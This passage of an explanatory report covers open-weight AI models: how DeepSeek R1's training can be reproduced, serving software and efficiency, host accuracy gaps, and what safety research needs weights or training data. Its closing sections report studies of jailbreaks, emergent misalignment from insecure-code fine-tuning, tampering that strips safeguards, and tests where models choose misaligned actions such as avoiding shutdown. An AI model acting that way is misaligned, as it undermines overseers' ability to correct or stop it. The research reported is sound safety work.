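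The formula also left some decisions open. DeepSeek writes it for whole answers, but a programmer has to decide how much weight each token gets when answers differ greatly in length. The Dr. GRPO paper identified a length-related bias in GRPO and corrected it. DeepSeek also credits one of its researchers with a "large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO, so a group that took the formula from the preprint and used the usual 20% clipping limit was probably running a different method from DeepSeek's.

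In the revised version, DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a 16B model. PPO did considerably worse when DeepSeek set a parameter called λ to 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0. A group that tried PPO with the default could easily have concluded that the older algorithm does not work for reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already warned that small procedural details can be critical to results in reinforcement learning.

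Other omissions mattered little. Reproductions got large gains without DeepSeek's own questions, and 8,000 to 40,000 public ones were enough for small models. SimpleRL-Reason used PPO, so GRPO was not essential either. DeepSeek does not specify which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation it used, but with 16 answers per group their results differ by only about 3%, and by the same factor for every question.

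### Whether a report without the data is enough

Some standards for AI research accept a released model in place of the materials needed to rebuild it. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, includes a conference checklist whose guidelines say that researchers may need either to make a model replicable with the same dataset or to provide access to the model. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, and that this lets others verify and improve the algorithms.

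An AI governance researcher, who also published a critical commentary on the *Nature* paper, takes the opposite view in the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The researcher compares a model without transparent data to a chemistry experiment with secret reagents, and complains that the supplement gives the number of problems but does not explain where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected them.

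That complaint is overstated. DeepSeek reports collecting 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and says its bug-fixing tasks come from GitHub issues. It also publishes several of the prompts it used to generate training examples. But the critic is right about much of the rest, including the 26,000 maths problems. DeepSeek says only that these came from exams and competitions held before 2023.

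The weights are enough to check whether R1's scores come from memorised questions, because anyone can test the model on questions written after its training. DeepSeek reports 75% on AIME 2025, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024, so memorised questions cannot account for most of R1's ability. DeepSeek also says it searched its data for ten-token sequences that matched test questions or solutions, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, though outsiders cannot verify this. It acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

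DeepSeek's report was detailed enough for other groups to begin reproducing its work on reasoning, and their results support the general claim that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improves reasoning in models that already have some ability. The stronger claim, that R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, is true only of its post-training. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining. To measure how much this contributed, researchers would have to remove the reasoning from the pretraining data, train the base model again and repeat the reinforcement learning. They cannot do this without the data, however detailed the report is.

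DeepSeek's peer-reviewed R1 paper included a breakdown of the post-training data, GPU-hours and safety tests, but its later technical report on DeepSeek-V4 has none of these. Peer review probably made the difference, since the original R1 preprint also lacked most of this information. Academic papers have gaps as well. *DyJR* answers "No" in its checklist to whether it fully discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. It provides the algorithm and main settings, but exact replication of some side studies requires additional parameters and archived records.

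In August 2026, Luo and colleagues, a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, released the data, code, settings and ten sets of weights for Puro-2B, a small language model that they pretrained for about $6,900. Because they controlled the whole process, they could compare different ways of finishing the training from the same checkpoint. Presenting the data in a planned order, with the better-rated text later, worked as well as spending an estimated 1.65 times as much on training with data in random order. Also averaging several late checkpoints raised the estimate to 2.4 times. After the same post-training, the model with ordered data and averaging was still better at school maths problems than the one trained on data in random order. Open-weight releases generally withhold details such as the order of the data, so these results suggest that a group could follow a published recipe closely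 and still get a noticeably weaker model.

Cost limits reproduction even when a developer discloses everything. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, another small, fully open model, would cost $719,000.

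## Serving software and efficiency methods

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has to pay to run it, and the cost depends heavily on the serving software. When DeepSeek-V4 came out, AMD's MI355X chips could barely run the Pro model. About a month later, better software had raised the output of the same chips more than a hundredfold. Developers have usually tuned their own serving software before a release, and they decide how much of it to publish.

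### Why a busy service runs a model more cheaply

To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the weights it needs from memory. For a single user, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. Hosts therefore use batching, in which their software fetches the weights once and uses them to process one token from each of many conversations. A popular service can share each fetch among thousands of users, so it uses less GPU time per token than someone running the model alone.

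V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model: each token uses only 6 of a layer's 384 experts. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but makes batching harder. In a batch of B tokens, an expert receives on average

B × 6/384 = B/64 tokens

Each time the software fetches an expert's weights, it processes about one token with 64 users and 64 tokens with 4,096 users. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may go to any of them. Large hosts use expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many GPUs that exchange tokens in every layer.

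Each conversation takes up memory too. The model needs information about all the earlier tokens to choose the next one, and recalculating it every time would be very slow. The software instead stores two sets of numbers for each token, keys and values, in the KV cache. A common design stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each with 128 numbers of two bytes. In a model with 61 layers, like V4-Pro, that comes to

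2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 61 ≈ 250,000 bytes per token

or 250 gigabytes for a conversation of a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model needs only about 2% as much as this common design, which would be about 5 gigabytes. Anyone with the weights gets this saving in principle. But V4 achieves it by mixing several kinds of cache, with different sizes and different rules for what to keep, and the standard method of managing cache memory assumes that all layers work alike.

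The last big saving comes from storing weights at lower numerical precision. Models traditionally use 16 bits per weight. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory needed for weights, and the amount of data fetched from it, by half or three-quarters, but can make the model less accurate. DeepSeek stores V4's experts at 4 bits and also rounded them during post-training so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. A host whose chips or software can't handle the 4-bit format loses part of the benefit.

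### DeepSeek's libraries and its 545% margin

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published much of the low-level software behind its V3 and R1 models.

| Software | What it does |
|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Calculates attention using DeepSeek's compressed KV cache |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and collects the results |
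| EPLB | Decides which busy experts to copy, and onto which GPUs |
| DualPipe | Overlaps calculation and communication during training |
| 3FS | Lets a cluster of machines read stored data quickly |

On 1 March, DeepSeek described how it combined such parts into a service and gave figures for one day. It had used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, they cost

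226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the software reused cache entries saved on disk, because the text began the same way as an earlier request. A server could process about 73,700 input tokens a second, including reused ones, or generate about 14,800 output tokens a second.

DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned by charging R1's prices for every token: $0.14 per million for reused input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output. Revenue would have been $562,027, which is 545% more than the cost, with a profit margin of about 85% of revenue.

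The profit margin was theoretical. DeepSeek acknowledged that it earned far less, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. The costs also left out research, training and staff. The throughput figures were more useful to other hosts than the margin, because a company that got 1,500 output tokens a second from a similar server now knew that it had a software problem.

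DeepSeek kept its complete inference engine private. In April 2025 it said the engine had grown out of an early copy of vLLM, an open-source serving engine, and depended on internal cluster management tools. The company said it did not have enough people to maintain a public version and would instead contribute reusable parts to existing projects. *DeepSeek-V4* describes V4's inference framework as largely the same as V3's and covers the changes to cache management in prose.

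### MegaMoE

With V4, DeepSeek released MegaMoE, which speeds up the exchange of tokens between GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each GPU sends out tokens, performs two rounds of matrix multiplication on the tokens it receives, and returns the results. If these stages run one after another, the arithmetic units sit idle while tokens travel. MegaMoE divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While a GPU processes one wave, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous one leave.

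DeepSeek reports that the overlap made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong software without it. The speedup was as high as 1.96 times for small-batch work that needs quick responses, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes only the version written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as open source.

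Huawei has been open-sourcing CANN, its software toolkit for Ascend chips, since August 2025, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). On the day of V4's release, Huawei added an optimisation guide and benchmark figures for the model. Shan and colleagues also report that part of DeepSeek's paid service ran on Huawei chips from that day. Outsiders therefore have public software for running V4 on Ascend, but they can't assume that DeepSeek uses the same software.

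### How much bandwidth a buyer needs

DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links between GPUs must be for MegaMoE to hide the communication completely. Let h be the number of values that represent a token between layers (7,168 in V4-Pro) and d the width of an expert's inner layer (3,072). An expert performs three matrix multiplications on each token. Each takes hd multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is 6hd operations. The GPUs send the token out at one byte per value and return the result at two, so they move 3h bytes. The ratio is

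6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

If a GPU can do no more than 6,144 operations in the time its link takes to carry one byte, the communication finishes before the arithmetic does. A buyer can find the bandwidth a chip needs by dividing its peak speed by 6,144, which gives about 490 gigabytes a second for a chip that does 3,000 trillion operations a second. A link faster than that would bring little benefit with this model, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance instead of adding bandwidth without limit.

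The threshold depends on the model. V4-Flash's smaller experts (d = 2,048) lower the ratio to 4,096, so the same chip needs about 730 gigabytes a second. The calculation also assumes batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, which a small host may not have.

Buyers should apply the figure to the slowest link that tokens must cross. Nvidia's B200 servers connect eight GPUs by fast links, and traffic between servers uses a slower network. A GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs by fast links. Shan and colleagues found it the best system for V4 in their tests, which they attribute mainly to how many GPUs can share the experts without using the slower network.

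### Moonshot's code for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published three pieces of infrastructure alongside the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts.

FlashKDA contains GPU routines for Kimi Delta Attention, which most of K3's layers use. These layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text, so long conversations need much less memory and computation. But the software overwrites the summary at every token. If two users send the same long document with different questions, the second request can reuse the work only if the software saved a copy of the summary at a point in the text they share. Saving a copy at every token would exhaust the memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM instead saves copies at the end of each prompt, at regular intervals such as every 32,000 tokens, and wherever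 a shared beginning appears for the second time. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot contributed code for this to vLLM before the release.

MoonEP does a similar job to DeepEP but also balances the work across GPUs. Suppose eight GPUs receive an average of 1,000 tokens each, but one holds a popular expert and receives 1,500. The other seven have to wait for it. EPLB reduces the problem by placing copies of busy experts in advance, but a single batch can still be uneven, as LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) points out. MoonEP plans temporary copies from each batch's traffic, so that every GPU receives exactly the same number of tokens. In Moonshot's tests on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, described in *MoonEP*, training with DeepEP slowed as the imbalance grew and eventually ran out of memory, while training with MoonEP stayed at a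 steady speed. The library supports Nvidia GPUs, and support for the Chinese Zhenwu chip is under review. It does not list Huawei's chips.

AgentENV is mainly useful for training. An agent learning to write and run programs needs a computer to practise on, and AgentENV supplies large numbers of small, isolated virtual machines. Moonshot used 51 million of them for K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

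The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* says that Moonshot opened "parts of its infrastructure". None of the three parts is a complete serving engine. Outsiders run K3 with vLLM or SGLang, another open-source engine. K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300 GPUs, and it needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs for efficient service, according to Hyperstack.

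Outsiders have already improved on what Moonshot released. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, made FlashKDA faster on Nvidia's H100, and within a day vLLM's engineers had confirmed the gain on newer chips and begun adding it to their own version. The company Inferact trained a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead, and K3 then checks those predictions all at once. On 16 GB300 GPUs, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per check in coding but only 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict.

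Models can now do some of this engineering. Moonshot says in its announcement on the Kimi website that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising GPU routines late in development. Withholding such routines gives a developer less of an advantage if anyone who downloads the model can ask it to write new ones.

### How long outsiders took to serve V4 well

Shan and colleagues tested public software for V4-Pro from the day of its release in April until early June.

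| Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | vLLM and SGLang ran V4-Pro on Nvidia GPUs without major problems; AMD's MI355X gave each user only 1–2 tokens a second |
| 3 | SGLang added support for V4's built-in draft module |
| 9 | Shan and colleagues had traced invalid output from Nvidia's own engine to a bug |
| About 30 | Output on the MI355X had grown more than a hundredfold |
| 42 | vLLM produced about 1.7 times as many tokens on the B200 as on day 0 |

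The B200 comparison holds hardware, electricity and speed per user constant, so the whole gain came from software. A company renting those GPUs in April would have paid about 70% more per token than one renting them in June. On the MI355X, much of the delay came from missing routines. AMD's engineers started with slow general-purpose code, replaced it piece by piece and got the 4-bit experts working a few days after their first fixes. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day.

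LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes the new cache system that the SGLang team built to run V4. The model's attention needs three stores of keys and values, plus two more for tokens it has not yet compressed. Each store discards old entries by its own rules, but all must stay consistent when users share the beginning of a text. With the new system, SGLang's speed on B200 GPUs fell only from 199 to 180 tokens a second as the text grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. The rival engine in the comparison did not return answers in time for texts above 200,000 tokens. LMSYS was testing its own product, and it warns that the results are a first-day snapshot and that better settings for the other engine may exist.

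LMSYS also thanks DeepSeek for working with it before the launch. The engineers who supported V4 on the first day therefore had DeepSeek's help as well as the published files, and their speed doesn't show how long a team without that help would take. Shan and colleagues didn't compare public software with DeepSeek's private engine, so their measurements can't show how much of DeepSeek's advantage remained in June.

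### The same weights on different hosts

Software can also change what a model writes, as the bug in Nvidia's engine, TensorRT-LLM, shows. One routine supported only a layer width of 4,096, which V4-Flash uses, and a check stopped the program when someone tried to run V4-Pro, whose width is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without adding support for the larger model. For more than a week, anyone who ran Pro with the default settings got corrupted text and no error message. Users could easily have blamed the model instead of the software.

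Chat templates cause subtler errors. A template turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers for the user's messages, the model's answers and the results of tools. The model learned one arrangement in training, and a host that departs from it may get worse answers or garbled tool calls. K3's format is complicated enough that Moonshot supplies a program to build the sequence, and vLLM's engineers had to reimplement it. Missing instructions can also matter. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the French government's model-comparison site at first ran open-weight models without the default instructions that closed models usually carry, which may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. The paper also warns that some hosts may use lower precision without disclosing it.

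OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test case because many companies host it. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a Japanese-language comparison of 16 services, combines tests of tool use, hard questions and long documents. It gives each service's score as a percentage of a reference service's score.

| Service | Accuracy relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% |
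| CoreWeave, Parasail, SambaNova | 98% |
| Nebius, Scaleway | 97% |
| DeepInfra (two versions) | 97% and 84% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% |
| Novita | 91% |
| Cerebras | 87% |
| Groq | 86% |
| Together AI | 77% |
| Google | 72% |

The remaining two services had no score. Some of the tests are small, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but the 26-point gap between Google and CoreWeave almost certainly is not. A service can be fast without losing accuracy, since SambaNova generates about 700 tokens a second and still scored 98%.

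In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compare 19 services running the same OpenAI model. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths contest ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six services that advertised 8-bit or "turbo" versions averaged 9 points less than the 13 they class as full-precision. They attribute the gap to rounding, but this explanation is incomplete because OpenAI released most of the model's weights at about 4 bits. An 8-bit copy need not lose any information from those weights, so the lower accuracy may have come from rounding other numbers or from other shortcuts.

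The two comparisons also disagree. Gao and colleagues used Cerebras as their standard of correctness and put Groq in the group with no loss, while Artificial Analysis gives these two services 87% and 86%. The comparisons used different tests, which could explain this. Tool use depends on the template and on the software that interprets the model's output, which a maths contest hardly tests.

Hosts can fix such problems. Nils Durner, a coding blogger, reports that Amazon Bedrock's version of gpt-oss-120b once scored 6.3 points below the leading service on a set of hard science questions and about 10% below it on AIME 2025. Bedrock's version now leads the Artificial Analysis table, although on different tests.

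Moonshot offers the Kimi Vendor Verifier for finding these faults. Its first version, from 2025, sent the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then compared when the model called a tool and whether the calls followed the required format. Agents depend on that format because a program can't carry out a malformed call. Durner also cites figures for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, where hosts fell short by up to 19.08 points in similarity to the official implementation. This kind of test requires a trusted original, which a developer that sells access to its own model can easily provide. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a host won't change its software afterward.

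Researchers who run models on their own machines face the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared serving engines and found that the choice of engine often shifted a benchmark score by several percentage points, most of all for reasoning models. The order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, which qualifies the paper's claim that such shifts can alter rankings. Individual answers changed more than total scores. Two engines can both score 70%, for example, but differ on many of the questions they get right. Durner saw differences of 10 points or more in security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b when he changed both the GPU and the engine.

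A paper that names only the model leaves out part of its method. It should also state the host or engine, the version and the precision. Researchers can catch the worst errors with little effort by first repeating one of the developer's published tests, as the US government's evaluators did with V4.

### Batch invariance and repeating an experiment

Even a single host with unchanged software can give different answers to the same question. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

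GPUs add up thousands of numbers at each step and round as they go, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. Serving software often changes that order to suit the size of the batch, which makes one user's result depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. This can happen even when the software is set to always choose the most likely token.

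DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant software for V4, meaning that a token's results are identical to the last bit whatever else is in the batch. Engines commonly split the attention calculation for one long text among several parts of a GPU, which is fast but changes the order of addition. DeepSeek uses one routine that keeps each text on a single part and another that uses several parts but adds in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, it replaced Nvidia's standard library with DeepGEMM. It reports negligible overhead for the attention routines and says its matrix routines match or beat the usual method in most major cases.

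DeepSeek wanted exact agreement largely for its own training. In reinforcement learning, the serving software writes the answers and the training software recalculates their probabilities. Before the first update, the two programs' probabilities should match exactly. In LMSYS's public training setup for V4-Flash, the log probabilities differed by about 0.023 at the first step, or roughly 2% per token, but training still went smoothly. LMSYS also kept some operations in a fixed order to avoid random errors, which reduced its training speed by 10–15%.

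Batch invariance keeps other users' traffic from affecting a model's output, so a second run with the same weights, code, hardware, settings and random seed can reproduce the first exactly. Two hosts can still produce different outputs, because they may use different routines or precision. An outside engine running V4's weights is not automatically batch-invariant. SGLang, for instance, splits up one of V4's calculations to run faster with small batches, and LMSYS does not describe the result as batch-invariant.

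Researchers who can't get identical results from repeated runs can run a test many times and report the average and the spread. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis did this in its first comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts. Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 2025 contest 32 times on each host, enough to distinguish a consistently worse host from one that had a bad run.

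## What safety researchers can study with weights alone and with a full release

A researcher who downloads a model can keep the same weights for years and run every test on them. A company that only sells access can change or withdraw its model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat an earlier experiment. Weights also allow experiments that a paid service does not. But the cause of a behaviour often lies in the training, which the weights do not directly record.

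Suppose that a model sometimes helps with harmful requests. How far outsiders can investigate depends on what they have.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What they can learn about the harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service only | Send prompts and read the answers | How often the current version gives them |
| Post-trained weights | Repeat tests on a fixed model, examine its internal calculations, train it further | Which conditions and which parts of the model affect them |
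| Base model and checkpoints | Run the same tests on earlier versions | At which stage of training they became more or less common |
| Training data | Search the examples and compare them | Which examples probably encouraged them |
| Data, code and enough computing power | Train again with one change | Whether those examples really were a cause |

### What researchers do with open weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how scientists use open-weight models. It covers papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. The review distinguishes eight kinds of use, five of which require weights. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in one of those five ways, though this count includes 16 duplicates because some papers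 used several models.

| Use | Does it need weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compressing a model | Yes | 27% |
| Other modifications | Yes | 16% |
| Continuing the pretraining | Yes | 8% |
| Combining models | Yes | 8% |
| Testing hardware | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | No | Not counted |

Some companies offer limited fine-tuning of their closed models. OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training examples and did not let researchers look inside the model. In the 137 papers on closed models in the review, researchers relied almost entirely on prompting.

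In one safety study in the review, researchers in Singapore examined the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models, identified several that were critical for safety, and edited them. The edited models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and still handled ordinary prompts well. Nobody could examine and edit a model's layers this way through a paid service.

The percentages do not show how much AI research depends on weights, because Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights, starting with the most cited. None of the eight families came with its pretraining data, so the review cannot show what further research the data would have allowed.

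### Tests and fine-tuning on a fixed model

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly, with the same weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this to test the common idea that reasoning makes a model safer. They sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request.

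| Qwen3 size (billions of weights) | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, and the increase was statistically significant at the three smallest. Each pair of results comes from one set of weights, so differences in training can't explain the increase. The experiment doesn't show what in Qwen3's training made it less careful when it reasons.

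Weights also let researchers create a problem on purpose and study how it develops. A well-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-weight Qwen3, on insecure code for 40 steps and saved checkpoints during training. In five of the seven runs that produced the problem, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding skill. They needed only the weights because they made the checkpoints themselves. Studying the developer's own training in this way would require the developer's checkpoints.

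### Checkpoints show when a behaviour arose

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes such checkpoints. Its OLMo 3 models come in two main versions, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons before answering. Both start from the same base model and go through three stages of post-training. Each is trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of answers, where it learns to favour the one marked as better (preference training), and finally with reinforcement learning.

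Latif and colleagues tested twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion weights on two collections of harmful requests.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after worked examples | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after worked examples | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

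Worked examples made the model much safer, and preference training then undid part of the gain in both versions. Someone with only the finished Instruct model would measure 9.8% on AILuminate but could not tell that the rate was half that before preference training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the values a model expresses and also found OLMo 3 less safe after preference training.

Ai2 also trained five small versions by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model and 55.7% for the version trained on general chat. So the effect of reinforcement learning on safety depends heavily on what it rewards. Researchers cannot tell from the checkpoints which examples or rewards were responsible. They also cannot conclude that reasoning made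 Think less safe than Instruct, because the two versions had different training data as well.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Ai2 publishes the individual pairs of answers it uses for preference training, so outsiders could look for the cause of the weaker refusals. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, did this for the earlier OLMo 2 7B, which had started complying with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the pairs that encouraged this. Removing those pairs and repeating the preference training reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. The reduction was 78% when the researchers kept the pairs but swapped the "better" and "worse" labels. Many of the labels had apparently been the wrong way round, which nobody could have seen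 from the weights alone.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined OLMo 3's preference data before any training. They looked for concepts in a model's internal activity that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They predicted that preference training would strengthen the concepts more common in preferred answers and weaken the others. According to Goodfire, where the work was done, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. The analysis showed that the data would make the model easier to jailbreak. It also revealed changes that few people would think to test for. For example, Ai2 reports that the model became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

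The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that filtering OLMo's fine-tuning examples changed refusal but had little effect on other behaviours. A liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides persisted, and they appeared even when the model was fine-tuned only on coding problems. The researchers suspect that the model had picked up these behaviours before post-training. They used a shortened version of OLMo's training, so the results might differ with full training. But if they are right, researchers looking for the causes of such behaviours would need the earlier training text as well as the post-training data.

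### Retraining with one change

The most demanding kind of experiment changes that earlier text and trains the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to behave dangerously. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI they saw. Two received extra synthetic documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

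The researchers then described 4,174 situations to the models and offered two actions for each. One of the two was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
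| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 6% on the second group shows that the model had not simply memorised the right answers. After identical post-training with OLMo 3's data, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary data.

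The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The extra documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on the second group, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and their error margins cover only changes in prompt wording, so the margins don't show how much two identical training runs would differ. Multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model does when it can act.

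An outsider with only a base model could repeat part of this. Adding the good examples in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and anyone with base weights can continue training on new text. Removing text, however, requires the original data and training from scratch. Each of these runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. At the same hourly rate, Ai2 puts the cost of its 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 at $2.75 million.

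### OLMo 3, Apertus, Marin and Nemotron

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete of the well-known releases. The models have 7 or 32 billion weights. Ai2 published the exact text it trained them on, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and the 9-trillion-token pool it had selected from. It also released all the intermediate checkpoints, the code for training, data processing and evaluation, and the training logs. The first *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for looking up which text the model had seen at each step.

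Ai2 also offers a tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (2025), that highlights passages in a model's answer that match its training data and shows the documents they appear in. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but doesn't prove that it learned it there.

Apertus and Marin are both fully open. Apertus is a Swiss public model with up to 70 billion weights, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has released base models with 8 and 32 billion weights. OLMo 3's base models beat both in Ai2's tests. Ai2 also compared finished models, including K2-V2, which is also fully open.

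| Model | Weights (billions) | AIME 2025 (maths) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 32 | 78.1% | 57.5% | 83.3% |
| K2-V2 Instruct | 70 | 70.3% | 64.0% | 78.4% |
| Apertus Instruct | 70 | 0.1% | 27.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 32 | 70.9% | 67.3% | 90.2% |

Apertus does so badly at maths partly because it does not reason at length before it answers. OLMo 3.1 is close to Qwen 3, which came out in April 2025, although Ai2 trained it on only about a sixth as many tokens. Open-weight developers have since released far larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 50 times as many weights as the largest OLMo 3, and Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many. The latest entry in Lambert's October 2026 list of important fully open models is OLMo 3, from November 2025. Fully open models are therefore probably well over a year behind the strongest open-weight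 ones.

Nvidia has published only part of the training data for its Nemotron models. A researcher who finds a suspicious document in that part has a possible cause to test, but finding nothing doesn't rule out that such a document is in the unpublished data.

Even with a full release, researchers cannot trace some causes of a model's behaviour, because developers use other models to write, filter and grade training text. For instance, the maths problems that a Qwen model wrote for AMD's Instella are public, but people outside Alibaba cannot look up what shaped that Qwen model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) used public documents to reconstruct such dependencies and found 409 earlier models, datasets and other materials behind OLMo 3 Instruct and 465 behind Nemotron 3 Super.

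Other groups have used the OLMo releases in their own work. AMD built Instella with OLMo's code and data, and Tice and colleagues used OLMo models to help write their synthetic documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a project that estimates how much each kind of training document contributed to the model's ability to infer people's beliefs and intentions. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 released practice questions that it had checked against OLMo 3's earlier training text. Researchers can use these questions to test new reward methods without the leaked questions that make results on Qwen hard to interpret.

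### Sixteen open problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems. Several concern tampering, which means modifying a model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | 1. For which kinds of harm does filtering the data work? 2. How can developers filter across languages, media and model sizes? 3. How do unexpected abilities arise from the data? |
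| Training methods | 4. How can a model unlearn something in a way that survives tampering? 5. How can developers change particular beliefs without side effects? 6. Can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? |
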